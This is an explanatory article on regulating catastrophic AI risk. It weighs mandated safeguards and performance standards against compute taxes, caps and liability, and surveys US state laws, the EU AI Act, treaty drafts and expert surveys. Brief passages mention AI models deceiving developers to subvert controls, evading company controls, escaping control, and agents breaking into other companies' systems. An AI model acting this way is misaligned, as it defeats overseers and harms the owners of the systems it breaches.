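# Mandated safeguards and performance standards as an alternative to AI taxes and caps

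## What are mandated safeguards, performance standards, taxes and caps?

A government that wants to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe can require AI developers to take particular precautions (mandated safeguards) or to reach a particular level of safety (performance standards). It can also tax the risky activity or cap how much of it may happen. Economists have compared such tools for decades, mostly as ways to cut pollution, and they usually prefer taxes and tradable caps. Lawmakers who write AI safety rules have mostly chosen direct requirements instead. Whether that is a mistake depends a good deal on what regulators can find out about AI risk and how quickly that knowledge becomes outdated.

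"Catastrophe" has a fairly narrow meaning in this debate. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) uses it to mean high-impact, irreversible damage from AI development, such as a loss of human control over AI systems or severe misuse, like a bioweapon that kills a large part of a population.

### Why catastrophic risk is an externality

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, though not under that name, with factory smoke as one of his examples. The factory makes too much smoke because its owner keeps the profit but pays nothing for the smoke the neighbors breathe.

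Catastrophic AI risk has the same structure. In an example with made-up numbers, a company called Northgate expects to earn $2 billion from a new model. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would destroy Northgate, which is worth $500 billion, and cost everyone else $10 trillion. Northgate's own expected loss is $0.5 billion, so the release looks worth $1.5 billion to its shareholders. The expected loss to everyone else is $10 billion. If Northgate considers only its own gains and losses, it will release the model, leaving society as a whole $8.5 billion worse off in expectation.

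A disaster would harm Northgate's managers too, so they have some reason to be careful, but far too little given what is at stake for other people. Faivre and Cen argue more generally that private firms capture the gains from frontier development while society at large and future generations bear the risk. They also count the fear of a disaster, and whatever society spends in response, as harms that arise even if the disaster never happens.

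### Five ways to regulate one developer

Northgate is a *frontier developer*, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces the model's *weights*, the long list of numbers that holds what the model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Training also takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of calculation). A government worried about Northgate could do any of the following:

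- Order Northgate to encrypt its weights. This is a *mandated safeguard*: a specific protective measure that the law requires. Textbooks call it a technology standard or design standard.
- Forbid release until the model passes a set test, say by failing to give useful help with a list of bioweapon tasks. This is a *performance standard*. It sets the result and leaves the method to the firm.
- Order Northgate to write its own safety plan, follow it and document that it did. This is a *management-based standard*.
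- Charge Northgate a *tax* on every unit of computing power that it uses.
- Put a *cap* on the total amount of computing power, so that Northgate and its rivals together cannot go beyond it.

Mandated safeguards and performance standards are *prescriptive requirements* (critics often say "command and control"). Taxes and tradable caps are *market instruments* because they put a price on an activity. Management-based standards fit neither group very well, because Northgate has to do something but picks the measures and, to a large extent, the target. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely heavily on this approach. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes these two laws as a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risk.

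The tools differ in how much choice they leave the firm. If the law requires encryption, Northgate must encrypt even if it knows a cheaper way to keep thieves out. If the law requires only that a team of hired hackers fail to steal the weights, Northgate can use the cheaper method. Under a tax on computing power, it may leave the weights on an open server as long as it pays the tax. Critics of taxes worry about this last freedom because, as Faivre and Cen note, a firm may treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before.

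#### How a tax and a cap work

A *Pigouvian tax* equals the harm that an activity does to others. More exactly, the rate per unit equals the extra harm from one more unit. Write q for the computing power that Northgate buys, B(q) for what Northgate gains from it, p for the market price of a unit and E(q) for the expected harm to everyone else. Without a tax, Northgate keeps buying until the last unit brings in just what it costs:

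B′(q) = p

With a tax of t per unit it stops earlier, where B′(q) = p + t. The Pigouvian rate is t = E′(q\*), where q\* is the amount that satisfies

B′(q\*) = p + E′(q\*).

At that rate, Northgate stops exactly where a fully informed planner would tell it to, even though it considers only its own money. Economists call the planner's outcome the *first best*.

Northgate could respond to the tax by using less computing power, switching to an untaxed substitute, or raising its prices. Faivre and Cen point out that even raising prices can serve the tax's purpose, because customers then buy less. Switching helps only if the substitute does less harm than what it replaces.

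A cap fixes the quantity and lets the market set the price. In a cap-and-trade system, the government issues allowances that add up to the cap, and firms may trade them. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe two common ways to give out allowances for free. Under *grandfathering*, a firm gets allowances for a fraction of its historical use, A = γH, with γ between 0 and 1. If Northgate used 10²⁷ FLOP in the base year and γ is 0.9, it gets allowances for 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under *benchmarking*, allowances depend on the firm's current output and a set level of efficiency, so a firm that is more efficient than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell. Either way, Northgate could have sold each allowance it uses, so using one costs it the market price, much as a tax would.

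Caps can also work without trading. The simplest kind limits the size of any single training run, and most caps proposed for safety reasons are like this. Such a limit does not restrict the total, since a firm could do many runs just below it. But it suits the danger from one very capable model better than a tradable total does, because a tradable total would let one firm buy up everyone's allowances and use them on one giant run.

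#### Liability as a price charged afterwards

The five tools above all apply *ex ante*, before the harm can happen. Liability applies *ex post*: Northgate pays damages once its model has hurt somebody. It is still a kind of price. If Northgate expected to pay in full for any disaster, it would plan as if it faced a bill for one thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which matches the harm it imposes on others. Curl and Rozenshtein describe liability as a bit of both *ex ante* and *ex post*, since it deters firms beforehand and compensates victims afterward. But Northgate is worth only $500 billion, and a disaster would destroy even that. A firm that cannot pay the damages a court could order is *judgment-proof*, and the threat of those damages deters it less than it should.

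Curl and Rozenshtein do not think either ex ante or ex post rules are better in general. Ex ante rules matter more when the harm is irreversible or comes too fast for anyone to react. But they require lawmakers to predict the harm, which is hard with a technology that has so many uses, and a wrong guess can restrict a lot of harmless activity. Ex post rules let society learn from what actually went wrong, though that is little help after a catastrophe.

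Some proposals mix these categories. Faivre and Cen discuss a tax that exempts firms whose systems do well on a safety benchmark, though they warn that firms might game the benchmark. Such a tax is in effect a performance standard that a firm can ignore if it pays. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that a developer would pay up front and get back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. This partly resembles liability, except that the government holds the money before any harm occurs.

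### What the regulator does not know

A regulator with perfect information could make almost any of these tools work. Actual regulators lack three pieces of information, and much of the disagreement over which tool to use is about which of the three they lack most.

One is **what it costs each firm to reduce risk**. Encrypting the weights might cost Northgate $20 million and a rival $200 million, because the rival would have to rebuild its software. Each firm knows roughly what its own cost would be, but the regulator doesn't, and a firm that hopes to escape a rule has an incentive to exaggerate.

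Another question is **how large the harm would be**, which for a risk includes its probability as well as its size. Setting the Pigouvian rate E′(q\*) requires this figure, which Faivre and Cen think is hard to get even for ordinary harms. A gallon of water that a data center draws in a dry region does more damage than a gallon in a wet one, so a uniform tax per gallon is wrong in both places. For catastrophic risk, there is no series of past AI catastrophes to average, and they call the capability, the probability and the expected harm all "inherently speculative".

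The last is **what the firm actually does**. Regulators cannot observe risk directly, so they often tax or limit a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for it. Computing power is the usual proxy in AI. It does no harm in itself, but the most capable models have needed a lot of it, and it takes chips and electricity that outsiders can sometimes see. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that a search limited to large sites by the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that the group had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Satellites reliably spot data centers above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) but may miss smaller ones. A firm's conduct is harder to check than its chip count, because satellite pictures can't show whether Northgate's staff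 tested a model honestly or quietly switched off a safeguard to save time.

These gaps matter more for some tools than for others. To set a Pigouvian tax, officials must quantify the harm. To mandate encryption, they only need to be confident that it helps and that firms can afford it, though they may badly misjudge a firm with unusual costs. To set a sensible cap, they need some idea of both harm and cost. No tool works well if officials cannot tell whether Northgate complied.

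### Which AI taxes and caps have people proposed?

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, catalogs possible AI taxes. Ten fall on data centers, and the rest fall on things like chips, data, AI companies' revenue and automation. The aims listed in its summary are to raise public revenue, compensate the places around data centers for the costs they bear, reduce layoffs, discourage speculation by investors and curb corporate power, but they don't include lowering the risk of a catastrophe.

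In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the US Congress that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an excise tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. The revenue would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes other plans, including an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

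The nearest thing to Northgate's tax on computing power is Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would put a price on "computational processing". Leahey (2026) noted that the bill defines a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data. That is an odd choice because kilobytes measure an amount of data, and a computer can do very little or a great deal of arithmetic on the same 10 kilobytes. So even this tax would only loosely track the amount of computation, which is the usual proxy for risk.

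The best tax Faivre and Cen find for addressing catastrophe is one on excess or windfall profits, aimed at the large firms that gain most from the largest models. They concede that it would not put a price on any particular danger, since it falls on profit from good and bad uses alike. A tax that starts above a certain model size or amount of training would come closer, but they call such thresholds brittle and expect firms to restructure to avoid them. They are more hopeful about what the revenue could buy. The federal budget for 2026 provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and a tax on the industry could pay for many more inspectors. If that worked, it would lower risk by improving enforcement of other rules, not by making it more expensive for firms to take risks.

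Some proposals to limit quantities aim at safety, but Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade system is mainly meant to cut emissions and help universities and small companies compete. It applies to the computing used to run AI models. Safety is a side benefit, since they worry about a few giant firms being the first to reach human-level AI, with nobody able to check them.

Sanders has backed two bills with safety among their aims. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026 would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress has enacted a broad law on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This would be a rough cap on the growth of computing power in the United States. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) lists safe products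 among the bill's aims, alongside gains for workers and stable electricity prices.

The other bill, introduced by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September, deals more directly with catastrophe. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Its threshold depends on what a system can do, including whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, rather than on an amount of computing. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

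Only draft treaties set an explicit ceiling on training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) made an early case for one. A more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those from 10²² FLOP upward. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also prohibit using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train existing models, because the weights of many have been published and can't be recalled.

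There is little agreement on how much computing power a training cap should allow. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with hard caps on training, ranging a thousandfold from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi put the largest training runs at the start of 2026 close to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the loosest cap would barely have affected the leading developers, while the tightest would have set them back years. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), who proposed the 10²⁴ limit, would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system and use computing power as a proxy. In the version published in July 2026, they write that their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI methods could erode it and the political will for it does not yet exist.

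## What do AI safety laws require now?

The laws now in force also use FLOP, but only to determine which developers they cover. None of them limits how much computing power a firm may use or taxes catastrophic risk. Most of the duties they impose are either management-based standards or *disclosure*, meaning that a developer must publish or report certain information. Few rules require a particular safeguard or set a level of safety that a model must reach.

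| Law | Who has to comply | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
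| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The three state laws share most of their definitions. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes any later training that the developer adds to a finished model. The largest training runs were already close to ten times that size at the start of 2026, so the laws cover the leading developers. The $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous year.

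All three define a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far below the scale of the disasters Faivre and Cen have in mind. But harm that builds up over many small incidents doesn't count, however large the total.

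### Plans that developers write for themselves

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists ten subjects that a large developer's "frontier AI framework" must cover. They include how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must publish the framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The same ten subjects appear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

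All three laws list topics that a firm's framework must cover, but let the firm decide what to commit to. Northgate must have a threshold for dangerous capabilities but chooses where to put it, and it must describe how it secures its weights but doesn't have to encrypt them. If it fails to follow its own framework, it can be fined. That gives a cautious legal department some reason to keep the framework vague, because a precise promise is easier to break and easier for a state's lawyers to prove broken. Northgate may also loosen the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

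The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. The Act doesn't define how much risk may remain, although "mitigate" and "adequately" suggest required results.

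In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then set their own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable, and may release a model only if it meets them. In effect, Northgate would have to write its own performance standard and meet it. It would also have to send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which can investigate. In California, no agency approves a developer's framework before the developer relies on it.

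South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, takes much the same approach. It requires developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for handling incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

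Illinois has gone furthest in checking whether firms follow their own safety documents. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this as the law's main departure from earlier ones, which relied on documents that developers produced themselves. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

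But the Illinois audit covers compliance. The auditor reports whether the firm has substantially followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe, so Northgate could pass with a reckless threshold for help with bioweapons if it kept to that threshold.

### What developers have to disclose

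Every frontier developer in the three states, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases a new model. Smaller firms' reports cover little more than contact details, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

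Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries stay confidential. Internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release, for instance by getting around the controls on the company's own computers. The three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

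Under all three laws, a developer must report unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so this rule doesn't require a report of stolen weights until somebody is hurt. The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The state laws handle misbehavior by the model itself better. Even if nobody has been harmed, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

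The states' deadlines for reporting an incident differ more than their definitions of one. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one happened. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

### The few safeguards and results that the law names

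California and Illinois require one specific organizational safeguard. A large developer must give its safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Both states also ban retaliation against safety staff who take serious concerns to the authorities.

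Europe comes closer to technical mandates. The AI Act itself requires adversarial testing. The Code's security appendix lists specific measures for protecting weights, including encryption. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, so Northgate could still leave its weights unencrypted if it had an equally good alternative.

China has the clearest performance standard. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee issued TC260-003, which set pass marks for chatbots and similar services and later became the basis for a national standard. At least 90% of a model's answers to a random sample of test questions had to be acceptable, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should refuse. It could refuse no more than 5% of ordinary questions, so a developer couldn't pass with a model that refused everything.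 The tests covered political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses. China is therefore an exception in the form of its rule, but the figures don't measure catastrophic risk. They show that a regulator can write a numerical standard for a language model when it has a fairly definite idea of which answers it wants to prevent.

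American lawmakers have considered stricter requirements that did not become law. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have mandated a safeguard by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

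New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before release and carry out annual safety reviews, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

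The rule against "unreasonable risk" would have been a loose performance standard, with no number or test. Northgate would not have known whether its risk was unreasonable until a court decided.

### Fees, registration and the power to stop a model

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running that state's law. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact people, but nothing about safety. Neither law requires a developer to pass a test before filing, so the requirement is weaker than a license, and the payment, though it resembles a tax, goes toward running the law. A developer that operates without filing the statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus whatever it owes.

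The charge covers the agency's expenses, which large developers split pro rata regardless of how much risk each one takes. It is therefore not a Pigouvian tax either, and Northgate would not pay less by making its model safer.

New York's office, which sits within the Department of Financial Services, could make the law tougher without a new vote. It may write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting and publication requirements, but this power concerns information and doesn't clearly extend to ordering a particular safeguard. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

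The European Commission has the strongest power over individual models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply, up to a maximum of €600 million for a firm with €20 billion in turnover. In the three states, the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, a two-thousandth of the $2 billion that Northgate expects to earn from its model. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

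### The White House accord

At the federal level, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. It has four layers: internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits, and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the text leaves room for later federal legislation.

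The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an outside auditor to do the same, by 31 December 2026. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that the companies are also to publish a roadmap for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline.

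Most of this is management-based, like the state laws, but two details are different. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Illinois audit doesn't require this assessment of the system itself, although a system can work exactly as intended and still be dangerous. The companies also promised to work toward a specific result, ensuring that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. But this promise is weaker than a duty to achieve the result, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

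### The dispute over a federal law

It is uncertain whether the state laws will last. IAPP notes that a White House executive order from late 2025 tries to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois's law as part of the de facto national standard too, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. All three states let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a designated federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois also has an exemption that covers its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires equivalent independent audits.

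In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a license. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

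Much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, Northgate could release its model unless officials persuaded a judge that disaster was likely enough and close. Officials often won't have that evidence for a new model, because the firm knows far more about it than they do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, puts the burden on the developer. It would prohibit the deployment of an advanced system unless its developer took part in a federal testing program and gave officials the information they asked for, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill isn't a performance standard either, since it doesn't require a set score on the tests, but the government would at least learn something about the model before the public could use it.

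### What experts made of the options

One survey seems to count against mandatory rules. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the research institute RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to judge 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They used the Delphi method, in which the experts answered the same questions in three rounds, in January and February 2025, and could revise their judgments between rounds. The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the two most promising categories. They rated mandatory safety standards among the least promising, along with mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors.

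"Promising" here combines judgments about whether a measure would be desirable and whether it is feasible. The panel considered most categories uncertain on both counts. Over successive rounds, it grew more skeptical that most of them were feasible, and it thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years. A mandatory standard could therefore rank low because experts thought it would work badly, which is an argument against having one, or merely because they thought Congress would never pass it.

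The survey is also older than its March 2026 publication date suggests. The panel met after the EU adopted its AI Act but before the Code of Practice and all three state laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. The Illinois law, which requires the audits that the panel had rated poorly, passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Mandatory audits were therefore feasible in at least one state. The panel's doubts about Washington have held up better, since Congress still has not passed a comprehensive law and the accord is voluntary. Romanosky and colleagues had suggested that progress might depend on states and on voluntary measures.

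The votes in Illinois can't settle whether audits are desirable, and the first audits are still more than a year away. A Delphi study larger and more recent than RAND's points toward mandatory rules. Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 272 international experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, and gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for dealing with them. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, infers that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement behind it. The two panels don't directly contradict each other, because the larger one mainly assessed risks and responsibility, while RAND's compared legal tools. Someone could think voluntary action is inadequate and still doubt that a government would write a good mandatory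 standard.

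## Why do economists usually prefer taxes and caps?

Most economists would advise something like charging developers for the risk they create, but none of the laws described above does this. They argue that a price achieves a given amount of safety at a lower cost than a standard does, and also makes firms pay for the harm that safeguards fail to remove. However, Weitzman wrote in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the average Western economist has "at least a vague preference toward indirect control by prices", and that economic theory offers little support for such a general preference.

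### Cutting risk where it is cheapest

Suppose Northgate and one rival must together cut risk by 10 units, where a unit might be a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. Let *a* be the number of units a firm cuts. The *marginal cost*, or the cost of cutting one more unit, is *a* million dollars for Northgate and 4*a* million for the rival. Marginal cost rises because firms take the cheapest precautions first. The total cost is then *a*²/2 million dollars for Northgate and 2*a*² million for the rival.

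A uniform standard makes each firm cut 5 units, which costs Northgate $12.5 million and the rival $50 million, for a total of $62.5 million. The rival's last unit costs $20 million and Northgate's only $5 million, so the same safety would cost less if Northgate cut more units and the rival cut fewer. The total is lowest, at $40 million, when the two firms' marginal costs are equal. Northgate then cuts 8 units for $32 million and the rival cuts 2 for $8 million.

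A tax of $8 million on each unit of remaining risk produces this split without any official knowing which firm has the lower costs. Each firm keeps cutting risk as long as another unit costs less to cut than the tax. A tradable cap produces the same split, because the rival would rather buy allowances than pay $20 million to cut its fifth unit. The allowance price settles at $8 million.

The $40 million leaves out the tax itself, which is a transfer to the government rather than a cost to society. But the firms still have to pay it. If each began with 20 units of risk, 30 units remain in total and they owe $240 million in tax. They would much prefer to spend $62.5 million on meeting the standard, even though the standard costs society $22.5 million more than the tax does.

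How much a uniform standard wastes depends on how different the firms are. If one firm's marginal cost is *a* and the other's is *ka*, the least-cost split saves this share of the cost of the uniform standard:

((k − 1) / (k + 1))²

| Rival's marginal cost | Cost of cutting 5 units each | Lowest possible cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2*a* | $27.5 million | $27.3 million | 0.8% |
| 2*a* | $37.5 million | $33.3 million | 11% |
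| 4*a* | $62.5 million | $40 million | 36% |
| 10*a* | $137.5 million | $45.5 million | 67% |

So the saving from a price depends heavily on how much the costs of reducing risk differ among the few frontier developers, and nobody seems to have published those costs. The developers train similar kinds of models on similar chips, which suggests that many safeguards would cost them similar amounts. But some differences must be large. A rule on securing weights would force a developer that publishes its weights to change its business, while a rival that already keeps its weights secret would have to change little. The saving from a price is therefore probably small for precautions that every lab can add to what it already does, and larger for rules that restrict what a lab may release.

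EconPort's *Benefits and Drawbacks*, which draws on a public finance textbook by Jonathan Gruber, lists similar costs across firms as a condition that favors command and control, but adds that the government must also be able to find out those costs easily. AI regulators are far from being able to do this.

The waste may also reduce safety. Pressbooks' *Alternatives in Pollution Control* similarly argues that if the rules make clean air needlessly expensive, the public will probably settle for less of it.

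### Paying for the harm that remains

A firm that meets a standard pays nothing for the harm it still causes. Suppose a lab has installed every required safeguard and is considering one more deployment of its model, say in a chemistry service. The deployment is worth $1 million to the lab but still carries $2 million of expected harm to others. Under the standard, the lab goes ahead, and society is $1 million worse off. A tax equal to the expected harm would cost the lab $2 million, so it would drop the plan.

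This is the usual economic complaint that firms do too much of a harmful activity, even when they do it carefully. Officials could ban the chemistry service, but as Masur and Posner point out in *Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015), they would first have to know what it was worth. If it were worth $3 million instead of $1 million, the lab should offer it, and it would do so under the tax.

The size of this problem depends on how well the safeguards work. If they cut the remaining expected harm from $2 million to $20,000, the only harmful deployments the standard would allow are those worth less than $20,000 to the lab, so the mistakes would be small. But even a tiny remaining chance of a catastrophe can mean a large expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million.

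### Weitzman's rule

The $8 million tax in the example produced exactly 10 units of safety because the firms' costs were known. Real officials have to guess those costs. If they guess wrong, a tax produces more or less safety than they wanted, while a limit produces the amount they wanted but may make firms spend too much or too little on it.

Weitzman gave the extreme example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, where getting the number right matters far more than getting the flights cheaply. Ordering airlines and the military to supply planes would be inefficient, because flying costs some of them more than others. But announcing a price and waiting to see how many planes turn up would be worse, since too few would mean disaster.

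His rule covers the less extreme cases. Let *a* now be the total amount of risk reduction, B(a) its benefit to society and C(a) its cost to the firms. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit and is negative, because each further unit is worth less. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost and is positive. σ² is the variance of officials' error about marginal cost. The advantage of a price over a limit is then approximately

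Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ²/(2C″) = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²).

A price is better than a limit when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve (Δ is positive), and worse when it is flatter.

In a numerical example, officials expect marginal cost to equal *a*, so C″ is 1, but it is equally likely to turn out $2 million higher or lower, so σ² is 4. They want 10 units, and at that point one more unit is worth $10 million. A limit delivers 10 units in either case, while a tax of $10 million per unit delivers 12 if costs are low and 8 if they are high.

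- If every unit is worth $10 million (B″ = 0), the tax is better by $2 million on average, because firms do more when safety is cheap.
- If the value of another unit falls by $5 million with each unit added (B″ = −5), the limit is better by $8 million, because falling two units short is so damaging.

A limit is safer than a tax where damage rises steeply. Damage could rise steeply with computing power, if a certain amount of computing power produces a model that escapes human control. The case for a limit is weaker when the quantity being regulated is the probability of a disaster. If the disaster is of a fixed size, cutting its chance from three in a million to two in a million is worth as much as cutting it from two in a million to one in a million, so the marginal benefit is flat and the rule favors a tax.

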